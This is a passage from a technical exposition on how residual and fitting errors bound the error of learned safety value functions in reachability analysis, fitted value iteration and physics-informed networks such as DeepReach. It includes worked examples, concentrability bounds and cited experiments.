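The right-hand side is at least V̂ − c if c ≥ ε₊/(1 − γ). With that choice, V̂ − c nowhere exceeds its own update, and therefore

V̂ ≤ V_γ + ε₊/(1 − γ).

The bound on optimistic error depends only on the largest positive residual, ε₊. If a critic's residuals lie between −0.1 and +0.0005 at γ = 0.99, it can be at most 0.05 too high. The usual bound uses the largest absolute residual, 0.1, and allows an error of 10, far outside a range from −1 to 1. For a state with a failure deadline, the two improvements combine, and the optimistic error is at most ε₊(1 + γ + … + γ^T).

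The proof also shows how far a critic may have to be lowered to remove a positive residual. Subtracting a constant c is guaranteed to reduce the residual by only (1 − γ)c. To be sure of removing a residual of 0.001, one has to subtract 0.1 at γ = 0.99 but 1 at γ = 0.999. Subtracting 1 would leave no state with a positive value. A critic can also pass the one-sided test and still be useless, as the constant −1 is.

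A function that satisfies such an inequality in one direction is called a subsolution, and one that satisfies it in the other direction is called a supersolution. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, use one of each to bracket the probability that a randomly disturbed system is in a target at a fixed time T. If the lower function violates its inequality by at most η, they subtract η(T − t) from it, where t is the current time, and they raise the upper function in the same way. The violation is thus multiplied by the time remaining, as it was for a critic with a deadline. The inequalities must hold throughout the region, and Gim and colleagues warn that neither a low training loss nor the largest residual in a sample establishes that. They fully check the inequalities for a game with one state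 variable. Their experiments in three, four and ten dimensions test the quality of the candidate functions but do not certify them.

### Why a one-sided residual does not bound V_1

A critic below V_γ can still lie above V_1, because the one-sided test compares the critic with a discounted update, which contains the discount bias. For example, V_γ passes the test, although it is positive at distant states in the corridor.

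To lie below V_1 for certain, a critic must nowhere exceed its undiscounted update:

V̂(s) ≤ min{ l(s), max over a of V̂(f(s, a)) }.

This inequality is all that the earlier argument about exact solutions of the undiscounted equation needed to place them at or below V_1. Where the margin is above the critic's best next value, the discounted update exceeds the undiscounted one by

(1 − γ) ( l(s) − max over a of V̂(f(s, a)) ).

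The residual there must be negative by at least this amount. Under the stricter test, the value at each distance in the corridor can be no higher than the value one step closer to failure, so it is at most −1 everywhere in the corridor.

Discounting causes no problem in the other direction. If a critic is nowhere below its own discounted update, then V̂ ≥ V_γ ≥ V_1, so failure is unavoidable wherever the critic is negative.

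## How errors accumulate in fitted value iteration

The bounds so far use the residual of a finished critic. Training builds that critic over many rounds, and each round leaves a fitting error, the gap between the new critic and the Bellman update of the previous one. Each fitting error's contribution to the final value error depends on how many rounds ago it occurred and how often the dynamics lead to states where it is large.

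### Rounds of regression

Fitted value iteration is the plainest algorithm of this kind. It needs a starting critic V_0, a class F of functions, such as all networks of a certain size, and a sampling distribution ν over states. Round k has three steps:

1. Draw N states from ν.
2. At each of these states, try every action and compute the update B[V_{k−1}](s) from the previous critic.
3. Take as V_k the function in F that best fits these N values.

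The learned critic after K rounds is V_K. Let φ_k = V_k − B[V_{k−1}] be the fitting error of round k. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) traces this error to two causes: F may contain no function close to B[V_{k−1}], and the sample may be too small to find the best function in F.

Since V_γ = B[V_γ],

V_k − V_γ = φ_k + (B[V_{k−1}] − B[V_γ]).

By contraction, the bracket is at most γ‖V_{k−1} − V_γ‖ in size. Applying this round after round gives

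‖V_K − V_γ‖ ≤ γ^K ‖V_0 − V_γ‖ + ‖φ_K‖ + γ‖φ_{K−1}‖ + … + γ^{K−1}‖φ_1‖.

The weight of the starting error shrinks as γ^K, and the weight of each fitting error shrinks with every later round. An error's weight halves in 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and in about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári therefore concluded in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that it is better to use more samples, or a more powerful function class, in the later rounds.

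If the fitting error is at most ε at every state in every round, the value error is at most ε/(1 − γ) in the limit of many rounds. The residual bound has the same form but needs only one measurement, at the end of training. The fitting-error bound needs every recent round to be accurate, so a low loss in the last round is not enough.

Most safety critics compute their targets from a slowly changing target network instead of the previous critic. If this network moves a fraction τ of the way towards the new critic after each fit, each round multiplies the bound on the network's value error by 1 − τ(1 − γ) and adds τε, where ε bounds the error of each fit. The limit is still ε/(1 − γ), but with τ = 0.005 old errors take about 200 times as many rounds to fade.

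The minimum in B limits optimistic fitting errors just as it limits optimistic residuals. If every fit is ε too low, the parked car's value eventually falls by ε/(1 − γ), but if every fit is ε too high, the value rises by only ε.

If every path reaches an absorbing failure state within T steps, each round removes the initial critic's optimism from states one step further from failure, and none remains after T + 1 rounds. The accumulated fitting error is then at most ε(1 + γ + … + γ^T), the same deadline bound that applies to the residual.

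### What the greedy controller loses

A backup controller often takes whichever action the critic scores highest. The earlier bound on this greedy controller's loss started from the residual, but the same argument works from the critic's largest value error, d. One update brings the critic within γd of V_γ. It also brings the critic within γ(d + loss) of the value that the controller achieves, because the two differ by at most d plus the loss beforehand. Therefore

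loss ≤ γd + γ(d + loss), and so loss ≤ 2γd/(1 − γ).

*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives this proof for ordinary rewards. Substituting d = ε/(1 − γ) gives a limit of 2γε/(1 − γ)², which Scherrer credits to a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from fitting errors that accumulate over the rounds of training, and the other from poor decisions that accumulate over the steps of operation.

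Small value errors can lead to a large loss, as in the example of a robot in a narrowing corridor. At each door, the robot can enter a side room and keep its current clearance, or walk on to the next door, where the clearance is 0.19 metres smaller. The true value at each door is the current clearance, since the robot can always enter the room. Suppose the critic rates every room 0.1 metres too low and every place in the corridor 0.1 metres too high. At every door, walking on then looks 0.01 metres better than entering the room. A robot that starts with 5 metres of clearance hits the wall at the 27th door after the start, although no value was wrong by more than 0.1 metres.

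If the critics converge during training, the fitting error approaches the residual, and the earlier bound 2γε/(1 − γ) applies. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this lowers the bound on the loss from 19.8 to 0.198, where the margin ranges from −1 to 1. But Scherrer notes that fitted value iteration is not generally guaranteed to converge.

### From the largest error to an average

Least squares minimises the average squared error over the sampled states, so it doesn't control the largest error. Suppose a network fits 999 of 1,000 equally likely states perfectly and is off by 1 at the last, which may flip the sign of the value there. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.03. Munos notes that with n equally weighted states, the largest error can be up to n^(1/p) times the p-th root of the average p-th power of the absolute error. On a continuum of states, the ratio between the two has no finite bound.

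Munos avoids this by weighting each error by how often the system reaches the state where it occurs. Suppose that an error u at each state is at most the average of another error v over the possible next states. Suppose also that a system started from a distribution ρ lands in any region at most C times as often as ν samples that region. Then the average of u under ρ is at most C times the average of v under ν. C is called a concentrability coefficient. Munos introduced this kind of condition in 2003 for a related algorithm, approximate policy iteration, and extended the analysis to value iteration in 2007.

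Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, added the effect of finite samples. Their main theorem concerns ordinary rewards. The states form a closed, bounded subset of a Euclidean space, there are finitely many actions, rewards are bounded and 0 < γ < 1. The class F contains only functions bounded by V_max, V_0 belongs to F, and the coefficient C_{ρ,ν} defined below is finite. Then for every p ≥ 1, ε > 0 and δ > 0 there are numbers K, N and M such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

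‖V* − V^{π_K}‖_{p,ρ} ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)²) · C_{ρ,ν}^(1/p) · d_{p,ν}(TF, F) + ε.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T, V* | the Bellman operator for discounted rewards, and its fixed point, the optimal value |
| π_K, V^{π_K} | the greedy controller for the last critic, and the value it achieves |
| ρ | the distribution of states on which we judge the controller |
| ν | the distribution that supplies the training states |
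| ‖g‖_{p,ρ} | the p-th root of the average, under ρ, of the p-th power of g's absolute value |
| d_{p,ν}(TF, F) | the inherent Bellman error: the largest distance, over all g in F, from Tg to its best approximation in F |
| C_{ρ,ν} | the concentrability coefficient for future states |
| K, N, M | rounds, states per round, and sampled transitions per state and action |
| ε | the remainder, which more rounds and samples can make as small as we like |

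To define the coefficient, start the system from ρ and let it run for m steps under any sequence of policies. Let c(m) be the largest factor by which the resulting distribution can exceed ν in any region. Then

C_{ρ,ν} = (1 − γ)² (c(1) + 2γ c(2) + 3γ² c(3) + …).

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the c(m). At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, even before accounting for the coefficient.

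More data cannot reduce the inherent Bellman error, which depends on how well F matches the dynamics. Even when F contains the true value and every update is exact, the critics can diverge, as they do in counterexamples from the 1990s cited by Munos and Szepesvári.

The safety operator allows a similar failure, but only when the critic's values are too low. In a two-state example, both states have margin 0, A leads to B, and B leads to itself. The critic has one parameter, w, and assigns w to A and 2w to B, so w = 0 is exactly right. If w is negative, both updates equal 2γw, and the least-squares fit changes w to 1.2γw. At γ = 0.99, the error grows by 19% per round. If w is positive, both updates are 0, and one round corrects the critic. Clipping the critic at the lowest margin stops the growth, but the critic still marks both states unsafe.

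Farahmand and colleagues weaken the requirement on the data by replacing the largest density ratio with the root mean square of the ratio under ν, so a region with a high ratio matters less if ν rarely samples it. In their chain of 1,000 states, where every path drifts towards one end and ν is uniform, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root mean square approaches about 32.

### Carrying the argument over to safety

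B takes a minimum where T adds a reward, but the part of the proof that tracks errors survives. Write Δ_k = V_k − V_γ and assume finitely many actions. As before, ŝ is the next state under the critic's greedy action, here that of V_{k−1}, and s′ is the next state under the truly best action. The steps that bounded the effect of the residual now give

φ_k(s) + γκ′ Δ_{k−1}(s′) ≤ Δ_k(s) ≤ φ_k(s) + γκ̂ Δ_{k−1}(ŝ),

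where κ′ and κ̂ lie between 0 and 1 and come from the minimum, like the factor κ for a fixed policy. We can read such a factor as the probability that the transition goes ahead. Otherwise the minimum cancels it and the error stops there.

Dropping the cancellations can only loosen the bound, so

|Δ_k(s)| ≤ |φ_k(s)| + γ|Δ_{k−1}(s″)|,

where s″ is ŝ if Δ_k(s) is positive and s′ if it is negative. This choice of next state is itself a policy. Going back through the rounds therefore follows the system under a sequence of policies, which is the situation that c(m) describes. Averaging over ρ gives

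‖V_K − V_γ‖_{p,ρ} ≤ γ^K ‖V_0 − V_γ‖ + Σ γ^m c(m)^(1/p) ‖φ_{K−m}‖_{p,ν},

where the sum runs from m = 0 to K − 1 and c(0) compares ρ itself with ν. If no c(m) exceeds C and no average fitting error exceeds ε, the limit is C^(1/p) ε/(1 − γ). This bounds the value error. Bounding the greedy controller's loss takes another sum, along the path of that controller.

The sampling part carries over as well. For a single round, Munos and Szepesvári show that the average fitting error exceeds the best achievable in F by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

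N > 128 (8V_max/ε)^(2p) (log(1/δ) + log(32 N_0)).

Here N_0 measures how many functions in F can be told apart at the sampled states. They also require a large M, because the maximum of several noisy averages is biased upward. A deterministic system has no such noise, so one transition per action is enough. The proof they outline then needs only exact, bounded targets, which B also supplies. With fresh samples in each of K rounds, allowing a failure probability of δ/K per round keeps the total probability of failure below δ.

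Safety values require fewer states because they stay within the range of the margin, whereas V_max is 100 for rewards of up to 1 at γ = 0.99. For p = 1 and the same ε, a margin between −1 and 1 cuts the required number of states by a factor of 10,000. With that margin, the formula still requires more than 500 million states per round for p = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This is a sufficient condition, so many fewer states may be enough in practice.

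Robots usually reuse a fixed store of experience instead of sampling new states. Munos and Szepesvári also analyse the variant that reuses samples and find no serious loss of accuracy. When γ is close to 1, they expect it to make more efficient use of a given number of samples.

### When trajectories converge

Deterministic dynamics cause the main difficulty. The simplest one-step concentrability condition requires every transition distribution to be at most C times ν. When the dynamics are deterministic and the state space is continuous, no finite C satisfies it, and the same is true of Xie and Jiang's condition.

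C_{ρ,ν} is less strict than the one-step coefficient because it depends on the future states reached from a distribution of starting states. Munos gives a deterministic chain in which the one-step coefficient equals the number of states, while C_{ρ,ν} can stay small however long the chain is.

But clouds can shrink. Suppose there is only one control, which moves x to ax with a between 0 and 1, and let ρ and ν both be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. After m steps, the states fill only the interval from 0 to a^m, and their density there is a^(−m). It grows by the factor 1/a at every step, so c(m) = a^(−m) and

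C_{ρ,ν} = a(1 − γ)² / (a − γ)² if a > γ, and infinity otherwise.

At γ = 0.99, the coefficient is 4 for a = 0.995, 99 for a = 0.991 and infinite for a = 0.99. Munos and Szepesvári require c(m) to grow more slowly than γ^(−m), and a = 0.99 fails this condition. The bound derived above for safety values remains finite for somewhat smaller a. Its sum contains c(m)^(1/p), so it is finite whenever a exceeds γ^p, which is γ² = 0.9801 for squared errors.

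The condition a > γ means that trajectories must converge more slowly than the discount decays. At 50 steps per second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of 0.5 per second. A velocity that halves every second contracts at a rate of 0.69 per second, which is too fast for average absolute errors but below the limit of 1.0 for squared errors. When several variables contract, their rates add, so two such velocities exceed both limits. A robot with good feedback control has many variables that settle much faster. Raising γ lowers both limits. At γ = 0.9999, even a single velocity would have to take more than 139 seconds to halve for C_{ρ,ν} to be finite.

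The braking car is a harsher case, because c(1) is already infinite if the sampling distribution is spread smoothly over speeds. Full braking stops every car slower than 4 metres per second within a half-second step, and such a distribution gives a speed of exactly zero probability zero. Sampling states from real drives would help, because the data include many stopped cars. But c(m) covers every possible policy, and with continuously adjustable brakes one policy could stop many cars at exactly the same spot. No distribution can give every such spot a positive probability, so c(m) can still be infinite.

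A critic can still be accurate when an infinite coefficient makes the bound vacuous. The minimum in the backup can also remove the effect of the very transitions that make the coefficient infinite. In the example where x moves to ax, let the margin be 1 − x, so that the system moves towards safety. The present margin is then always the smallest, and the backup does not pass on optimistic errors. For every a, the critic therefore overestimates the value at any state by no more than its last fitting error. Pessimistic errors can still travel if they are large enough to push the next value below the present margin. If the margin is x − 0.1 instead, the paths converge on failure and optimistic errors near x = 0 can travel all the way back, so data coverage matters most in the states that lead to failure.

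Random disturbances make the one-step coefficient finite but rarely small. If each state variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, states are sampled uniformly, and every transition adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each variable, the coefficient is about 40 for one variable and about 4 billion for six. With squared errors, the bound uses the square root of the coefficient, which is still about 63,000 for six variables.

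Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, calls infinite coefficients in deterministic problems a severe limitation and examines a weaker condition. This condition compares ν only with the states that an optimal controller visits, and some choice of ν always satisfies it. Using it requires a different algorithm, conservative policy iteration, which changes the controller in small steps. This algorithm may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² to reach its guarantee, while a less cautious related algorithm needs only about log(1/ε).

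Some such condition seems hard to avoid for fitted value iteration with an arbitrary function class. Xie and Jiang cite a 2019 theorem by Chen and Jiang that learning from a fixed data set with a general function class requires some restriction on the dynamics.

### Finite-sample theorems for safety

*Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (Haesaert, 2014) applies fitted value iteration to stochastic systems and proves a finite-sample error bound that can be computed in advance and holds with a stated probability. The value in this paper is the probability of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps while avoiding forbidden states, rather than a worst-case margin. The problem uses this fixed horizon instead of a discount.

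For a discounted update with a minimum, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* leaves the question to future work. The paper points out that an update followed by a regression need not be a contraction, even when the update alone is. Its evidence for the learned critics is experimental.

The inequalities derived above also hold for the safety version of that operator, because min{l, γx} − min{l, γy} equals γκ(x − y) for some κ between 0 and 1. They bound the error when the concentrability coefficients are finite and the fitting errors are small on average, but they do not show that the critics converge.

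Other theorems from 2026 avoid the coverage problem instead of relaxing the condition. Jiang and colleagues prove that their discounted reachability operator is a contraction on all bounded functions, which applies to exact updates but not to regression. Rao and colleagues prove convergence for a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. Their method reaches the best task performance compatible with safety if every margin is multiplied by a large enough constant. The required constant grows without limit as the smallest relevant safety margin approaches zero.

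*RECREG* (2026) estimates the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps and switches to a recovery controller when that probability is too high. It proves convergence with probability 1 if the learning rates shrink suitably. Both convergence theorems describe the limit of infinite training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting as a practical weakness of reinforcement learning.

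*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) shows that a finite number of samples is enough to learn a policy for problems that limit the probability of violating a constraint. The theorem compares the learned policy with the best policy that satisfies the constraints with some room to spare. A second theorem shows that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the learner has to draw its transitions from a simulator, whereas a robot's recorded data contain only the states it visited.

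## Why a small average residual does not rule out wrong signs

Suppose the corridor that ends in failure has 10,000 states before the failure state, with the same margins as before: 1 in the corridor and −1 at failure. A critic outputs −1 at the failure state and 1 everywhere else. From distance 2 onwards, the next state's value is 1, so the update is also 1 and the residual is 0. The failure state has no residual either. At distance 1, the update is

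(1 − γ)·1 + γ min{1, −1} = 1 − 2γ,

which leaves a residual of 2γ. Averaged over all 10,001 states, the absolute residual is about 0.0002. Yet failure is unavoidable from every state in the corridor, and the critic calls all 10,000 of them safe.

At γ = 0.9999, the discount bias explains the critic's wrong signs at distances of 6,932 and above. At the other 6,931 states, V_γ is negative, so the critic has the wrong sign even for the equation it was trained on.

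The largest residual would reveal the fault, since it is 2γ, which is almost the maximum possible when values lie between −1 and 1. The average is small because only one of the 10,001 states has a nonzero residual. A test that draws states uniformly needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of including that state. Recorded data may not contain it, since operators try to avoid the state just before a crash, and the residual on the data is then exactly zero.

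### How one state spoils thousands

The value error at distance j is 2γ^j. All of this error comes from the single residual at distance 1, which the Bellman equation propagates back along the corridor. At γ = 0.9999, the average value error is 1.26, about 6,300 times the average residual. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows a ratio of up to 10,000.

A long corridor produces errors this large only when γ is close to 1, but a funnel can produce them at a smaller γ. Suppose 10,000 states all lead in one step to the same state, which leads to failure, as when every path down a slope runs through one gully. As before, the margin and the critic's output are both 1 at every state outside failure. At γ = 0.9 the only nonzero residual is 1.8, in the gully, so the average is 0.00018. The true discounted value at each of the 10,000 outer states is 1 − 2γ² = −0.62, so the critic is 1.62 too high there. The average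 value error is about 9,000 times the average residual, although 1/(1 − γ) is only 10.

Continued training removes the error in the corridor, but the loss barely changes. Each round of exact value iteration corrects one more state. After k rounds, the critic equals V_γ up to distance k, and the only remaining residual is 2γ^(k+1) at distance k + 1. At γ = 0.9999, the first 5,000 rounds lower the average residual from 0.0002 to 0.00012, while the average value error falls from 1.26 to 0.48. It takes 6,931 rounds for the critic to match the sign of V_γ in every state. Long before then, an engineer watching the loss would see an almost flat line close to zero and could reasonably conclude that training had finished.

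### What an average value error guarantees

An average value error, if one were available, would at least limit how many states can be badly wrong. Suppose the average of |Δ| is at most a. States with an error of t or more contribute at least t times their share to that average, so their share cannot exceed

a / t.

By Markov's inequality, if the average absolute error is 0.01, at most 10% of states can have an error of 0.1 or more, and at most 2% an error of 0.5 or more. A mean squared error gives a tighter limit on large errors, because the bound then divides by the square of the error threshold. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 means that at most 1% of states are off by 0.1 or more.

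The inequality also limits sign errors if the filter accepts only states where V̂ exceeds a positive threshold t. Any accepted state where V_γ is zero or negative must have an error above t, so such states make up at most a/t of the total. With a = 0.01 and t = 0.2, they make up at most 5% of all states. But if the filter accepts only a quarter of all states, up to a fifth of the accepted ones could have a zero or negative V_γ.

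These shares are measured under the distribution used for the average, but a controller visits states with different frequencies. It picks the action with the highest predicted value, which favours states whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose 1% of states are overestimated by enough that the controller would choose them over any other state, and it compares 20 possible next states with independent errors. The chance that at least one of them is overestimated this much is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A network's errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, which can make these mistaken choices rarer or more persistent, depending on where the errors lie.

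An average residual says even less, because it has to become an average value error before Markov's inequality applies. With a concentrability coefficient of C, the share of states with a value error of t or more is at most

C · (average |e|) / ((1 − γ) t).

Suppose an engineer wants at most 1% of states to have a value error of 0.1 or more. In the favourable case C = 1, the average residual must be at most 10⁻⁵ at γ = 0.99 and 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.9999. In the funnel, C is about 10,000, so the average residual must be at most 10⁻⁸ even at γ = 0.9.

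### Smoothness and its cost

The corridor critic jumps from −1 to 1 between neighbouring states. If the corridor is one unit long, the slope there is about 20,000. Many networks cannot change so abruptly, and if the slope is limited, the average residual gives a bound on the maximum residual.

Let the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions, and suppose that |e| has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If |e| reaches a peak of height h somewhere, it stays above h/2 within a distance h/(2L) of the peak. A ball of that radius inside the cube therefore contributes at least

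(h/2) · ω_n · (h/(2L))^n

to the average, where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions, about 5.2 in six). An average below this number rules out the peak. If the peak sits in a corner of the cube, only 1/2^n of the ball lies inside, and the average must be smaller by that factor.

For L = 10, the following averages suffice to rule out a residual of 0.01:

| State variables | Peak well inside the cube | Peak in a corner |
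|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5·10⁻⁶ | 2.5·10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 4·10⁻⁹ | 1·10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 3·10⁻¹² | 3·10⁻¹³ |
| 6 | 4·10⁻²² | 6·10⁻²⁴ |
| 9 | 3·10⁻³² | 6·10⁻³⁵ |

A more careful calculation helps little. A peak produces the smallest average when the residual falls away from it as a cone, at the maximum slope the Lipschitz constant allows. Integrating over the whole cone raises the interior thresholds to about 1·10⁻⁸ in two dimensions and 7·10⁻²¹ in six. A residual with exactly this shape attains these thresholds, so no argument from the Lipschitz constant alone can raise them further.

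Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which are spaced about 10⁻⁷ apart near 1, so rounding error alone is much larger than the required average in two dimensions. Sampling does not help either, because in six dimensions the cone occupies about 5·10⁻¹⁸ of the cube, and a billion uniform samples have roughly a one in 200 million chance of hitting it.

A Lipschitz constant of 10 is also optimistic. If one step never moves two states further apart and the margin is no steeper than the critic, the residual can be up to twice as steep as the critic. The critic, in turn, has to be steep wherever the true value is. Solanki and colleagues, in their paper unifying reachability and reinforcement learning, bound the Lipschitz constant of their travel-cost value by

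L_h (exp((L_f − λ)T) − 1) / (L_f − λ),

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, L_f the largest rate at which nearby states separate, λ the discount rate and T the deadline. With L_h = 1, L_f = 3 per second, λ = 1 per second and T = 5 seconds, the bound is about 11,000. The true value may be much smoother than that, but nobody can assume so without checking. The thresholds in the table shrink as L^(−n), so replacing L = 10 with 10,000 divides the six-dimensional one by another 10¹⁸.

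This would only establish that the largest residual is at most 0.01, which still allows a value error of up to 1 when γ = 0.99.

### Differential equations and the choice of loss

The same question arises for networks trained directly on a differential equation. A physics-informed neural network takes a state and a time as input, and training reduces how much its output violates the equation at randomly drawn points. The usual loss is the mean squared violation, called the L² loss. An L^p loss averages the p-th power of the absolute violation, so a larger p gives more weight to the worst points, and as p grows without limit, only the largest violation counts.

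Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, ask which of these losses guarantee an accurate solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. They study control problems with random disturbances and a cost that accumulates over time. Up to a known source term φ, their equation is

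∂_t u + ½σ²Δu − Σ A_i |∂_i u|^(c_i) = φ, with u = g at the final time,

where u is the value, σ the strength of the noise, Δu the sum of the second derivatives in the n state variables, and A_i and c_i positive constants set by the cost of control. A quadratic cost gives c_i = 2.

They call the equation stable for a given loss if the error in u and its gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the violations as these go to zero. Let p be the power in the loss for the equation, q the power in the loss for the final condition, and c the largest c_i, which must not exceed 2. Their theorem guarantees stability on every bounded region if

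p ≥ max{2, (1 − 1/c)n}, q > (c − 1)n² / ((2 − c)n + 2), and 1/r₀ ≥ 1/p − 1/n,

where r₀ = (n + 2)q/(n + q). The guarantee then covers the error measured with any power below r₀. For a quadratic cost and at least four state variables, these conditions come down to p somewhat above n/2 and q above n²/2. With 100 state variables, p must exceed 50 and q must exceed 5,000.

A second theorem shows that a small residual does not guarantee a small error when p is small. For one equation with a quadratic cost, and every p up to n/4, there are smooth functions that satisfy the final condition exactly and violate the equation by as little as we like, yet lie as far as we like from the true solution. The mean squared loss has p = 2, so the theorem applies to it when there are eight or more state variables. Neither theorem covers the range between n/4 and n/2.

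A narrow bump helps explain why dimension matters. Add to the exact solution a smooth bump of height 1, with width w in every state variable and duration w². Its second derivatives are of order 1/w², and so is the violation of the equation. The bump occupies a volume of order w^(n+2), so the p-th power of the violation adds up to about

w^(n + 2 − 2p).

If p is below (n + 2)/2, this goes to zero as the bump narrows, while the largest error stays at 1. Wang and colleagues prove a stronger result, with a counterexample in which the error remains large even when integrated over the whole space.

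Their theorems do not cover the safety value, whose equation has no noise term and contains a minimum. The bump argument still applies, and bumps are harder to detect without noise, because noise adds second derivatives, which are larger than first derivatives for a narrow bump. With only first derivatives, a bump of fixed height and width w in time and in each of the n state variables produces a residual of order 1/w on a volume of order w^(n+1). The integral of the residual's pth power is then of order w^(n + 1 − p), which goes to zero as the bump narrows if p is below n + 1. With two or more state variables, a small mean squared residual therefore cannot rule out a large error at some point.

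### Training on the worst points

Wang and colleagues tested their conclusion on a problem with 100 state variables and a known solution. Their training method starts from 100 random points inside the region and 100 at the final time. It moves each point 20 times in a direction that increases the squared violation there, then trains the network on the resulting points. The table shows the average absolute error relative to the true solution.

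| Training method, 100 state variables | Relative error |
|---|---|
| L² loss | 3.47% |
| L⁴ loss | 2.42% |
| L⁸ loss | 53.55% |
| L¹⁶ loss | 113.24% |
| Search for the worst points | 0.27% |

With 250 state variables, the search lowered the error from 6.74% to 0.95%. The search had to cover both parts of the loss, since moving only the points at the final time gave an error of 2.79% with 100 variables. Its step size also needed careful tuning. Steps four times as large gave an error of 8.8%, which was worse than with the ordinary L² loss.

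The poor results for L⁸ and L¹⁶ do not contradict the stability theorem. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of optimising such losses, which a few extreme points dominate. Both powers are also far below the 50 that the theorem requires, and they lie in the range where Wang and colleagues' counterexample applies to an equation of the same form.

A relative error of 3.47% is also far from the arbitrarily large error that the counterexample allows. Wang and colleagues prove that bad functions with a small loss exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. They report average errors, so the experiment does not show how much the error at the worst point improved. It does support searching for large violations during training, which takes 20 additional gradient steps per batch.

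### When an average residual does bound an average error

Some control problems are better behaved, such as the one in *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025). That problem includes noise in every direction and rewards the controller for acting somewhat randomly, which makes the best policy vary smoothly with the value. The paper's method alternates between estimating the value of a fixed policy and improving that policy.

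For a fixed policy, the equation is linear, so the value error satisfies the same equation with the residual as its source. If ρ is the discount rate and B the largest rate at which the motion expands or compresses volumes, a lemma in the paper gives

‖value error‖ ≤ ‖residual‖ / (ρ − B/2),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the integral of the square. To see where the condition ρ > B/2 comes from, take constant noise, multiply the equation by the value error and integrate. The discount contributes ρ times the squared error. Integrating the motion term by parts can cancel at most B/2 of that, and the noise term only helps. The same limit appeared for fitted value iteration with squared errors, where trajectories could converge at no more than twice the discount rate.

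Their main theorem covers the whole algorithm. If the discount is strong enough, the mean-square error is at most a constant times the sum of the largest residual and policy errors over the rounds, each measured as an L² norm, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. As written, the assumptions conflict, because they require noise everywhere but also require it to vanish outside a ball. Even without that conflict, the theorem would limit only the average error, so a narrow bump could still flip the sign of the value at some states. The proof also relies on noise and a smooth policy, and a safety value has neither.

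### Uniform convergence for DeepReach

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in a paper published in 2021, is a physics-informed network for reachability. It learns V(t, x), the best worst-moment margin from time t to a deadline T, by reducing violations of

min{ ∂_t V + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(T, x) = l(x),

where H is the fastest rate at which any control can raise V by moving the state, allowing for the worst disturbance. The original method minimises an average of absolute or squared violations.

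Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that if the loss goes to zero along a sequence of networks, the networks converge to the true value uniformly on every bounded region. For this theorem, Hofgard replaces DeepReach's average loss with the largest absolute violation, citing the result of Wang and colleagues as a reason. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a DeepReach network with a small average loss.

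It also assumes that the true value has a continuous gradient, which many safety values do not have. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the value usually has a kink where the better side changes. Hofgard does not consider this a problem for the test case of two aircraft on a collision course, but the margin there is the distance between the aircraft minus a constant, which has a kink at distance zero.

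The bracketing argument used earlier for subsolutions suggests that this assumption is unnecessary, and it also supplies the rate of convergence that the theorem leaves open. Suppose that the largest violation of the equation and the largest error at the deadline are both at most R. Subtracting R(T − t) + R from the network's output gives a function that lies at or below its margin everywhere and does not fall along the best control. It is therefore a lower bound on the true value. Adding the same amount gives an upper bound. With time in the units of the equation,

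|value error| ≤ R (T − t + 1).

The argument uses derivatives of the network but not of the true value. It requires trajectories to stay in the region where the bound R holds. Hofgard rescales time so that T = 1, and in those units the error at the start is at most 2R.

Hofgard took a network that had trained for 100,000 epochs on the average absolute violation, which takes about 16 hours on one graphics card. The network did worst when the aircraft faced each other. After about five more minutes of training on the largest violation among sampled points, the predicted unsafe set matched the true one more closely in that case, and the maximum error fell. The maximum error kept falling over 10,000 epochs, although training became somewhat less stable. Each step used the maximum over 65,000 random points, which can miss a narrow violation, so the improvement is evidence for changing the loss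 but does not check R.

### Measurements on learned safety values

Few experiments report an average loss and a worst error side by side. For a point mass with two state variables, Solanki and colleagues compared a learned travel-cost value with a numerical solution at 40,401 grid points. The mean absolute error was 0.0215 and the largest was 0.1006, nearly five times the mean.

How serious an error of 0.1 is depends on the size of the values. In the settings that Solanki and colleagues list for repeated runs of this experiment, the cost is at most 0.5 in size and λ is 1 per second, so the value is also at most 0.5 in size. An error of 0.1 is a fifth of that maximum. Under the earlier bound on the travel cost, it could give the wrong sign at any state more than about 1.6 seconds from the target. The mean error would suggest a limit of about 3.1 seconds.

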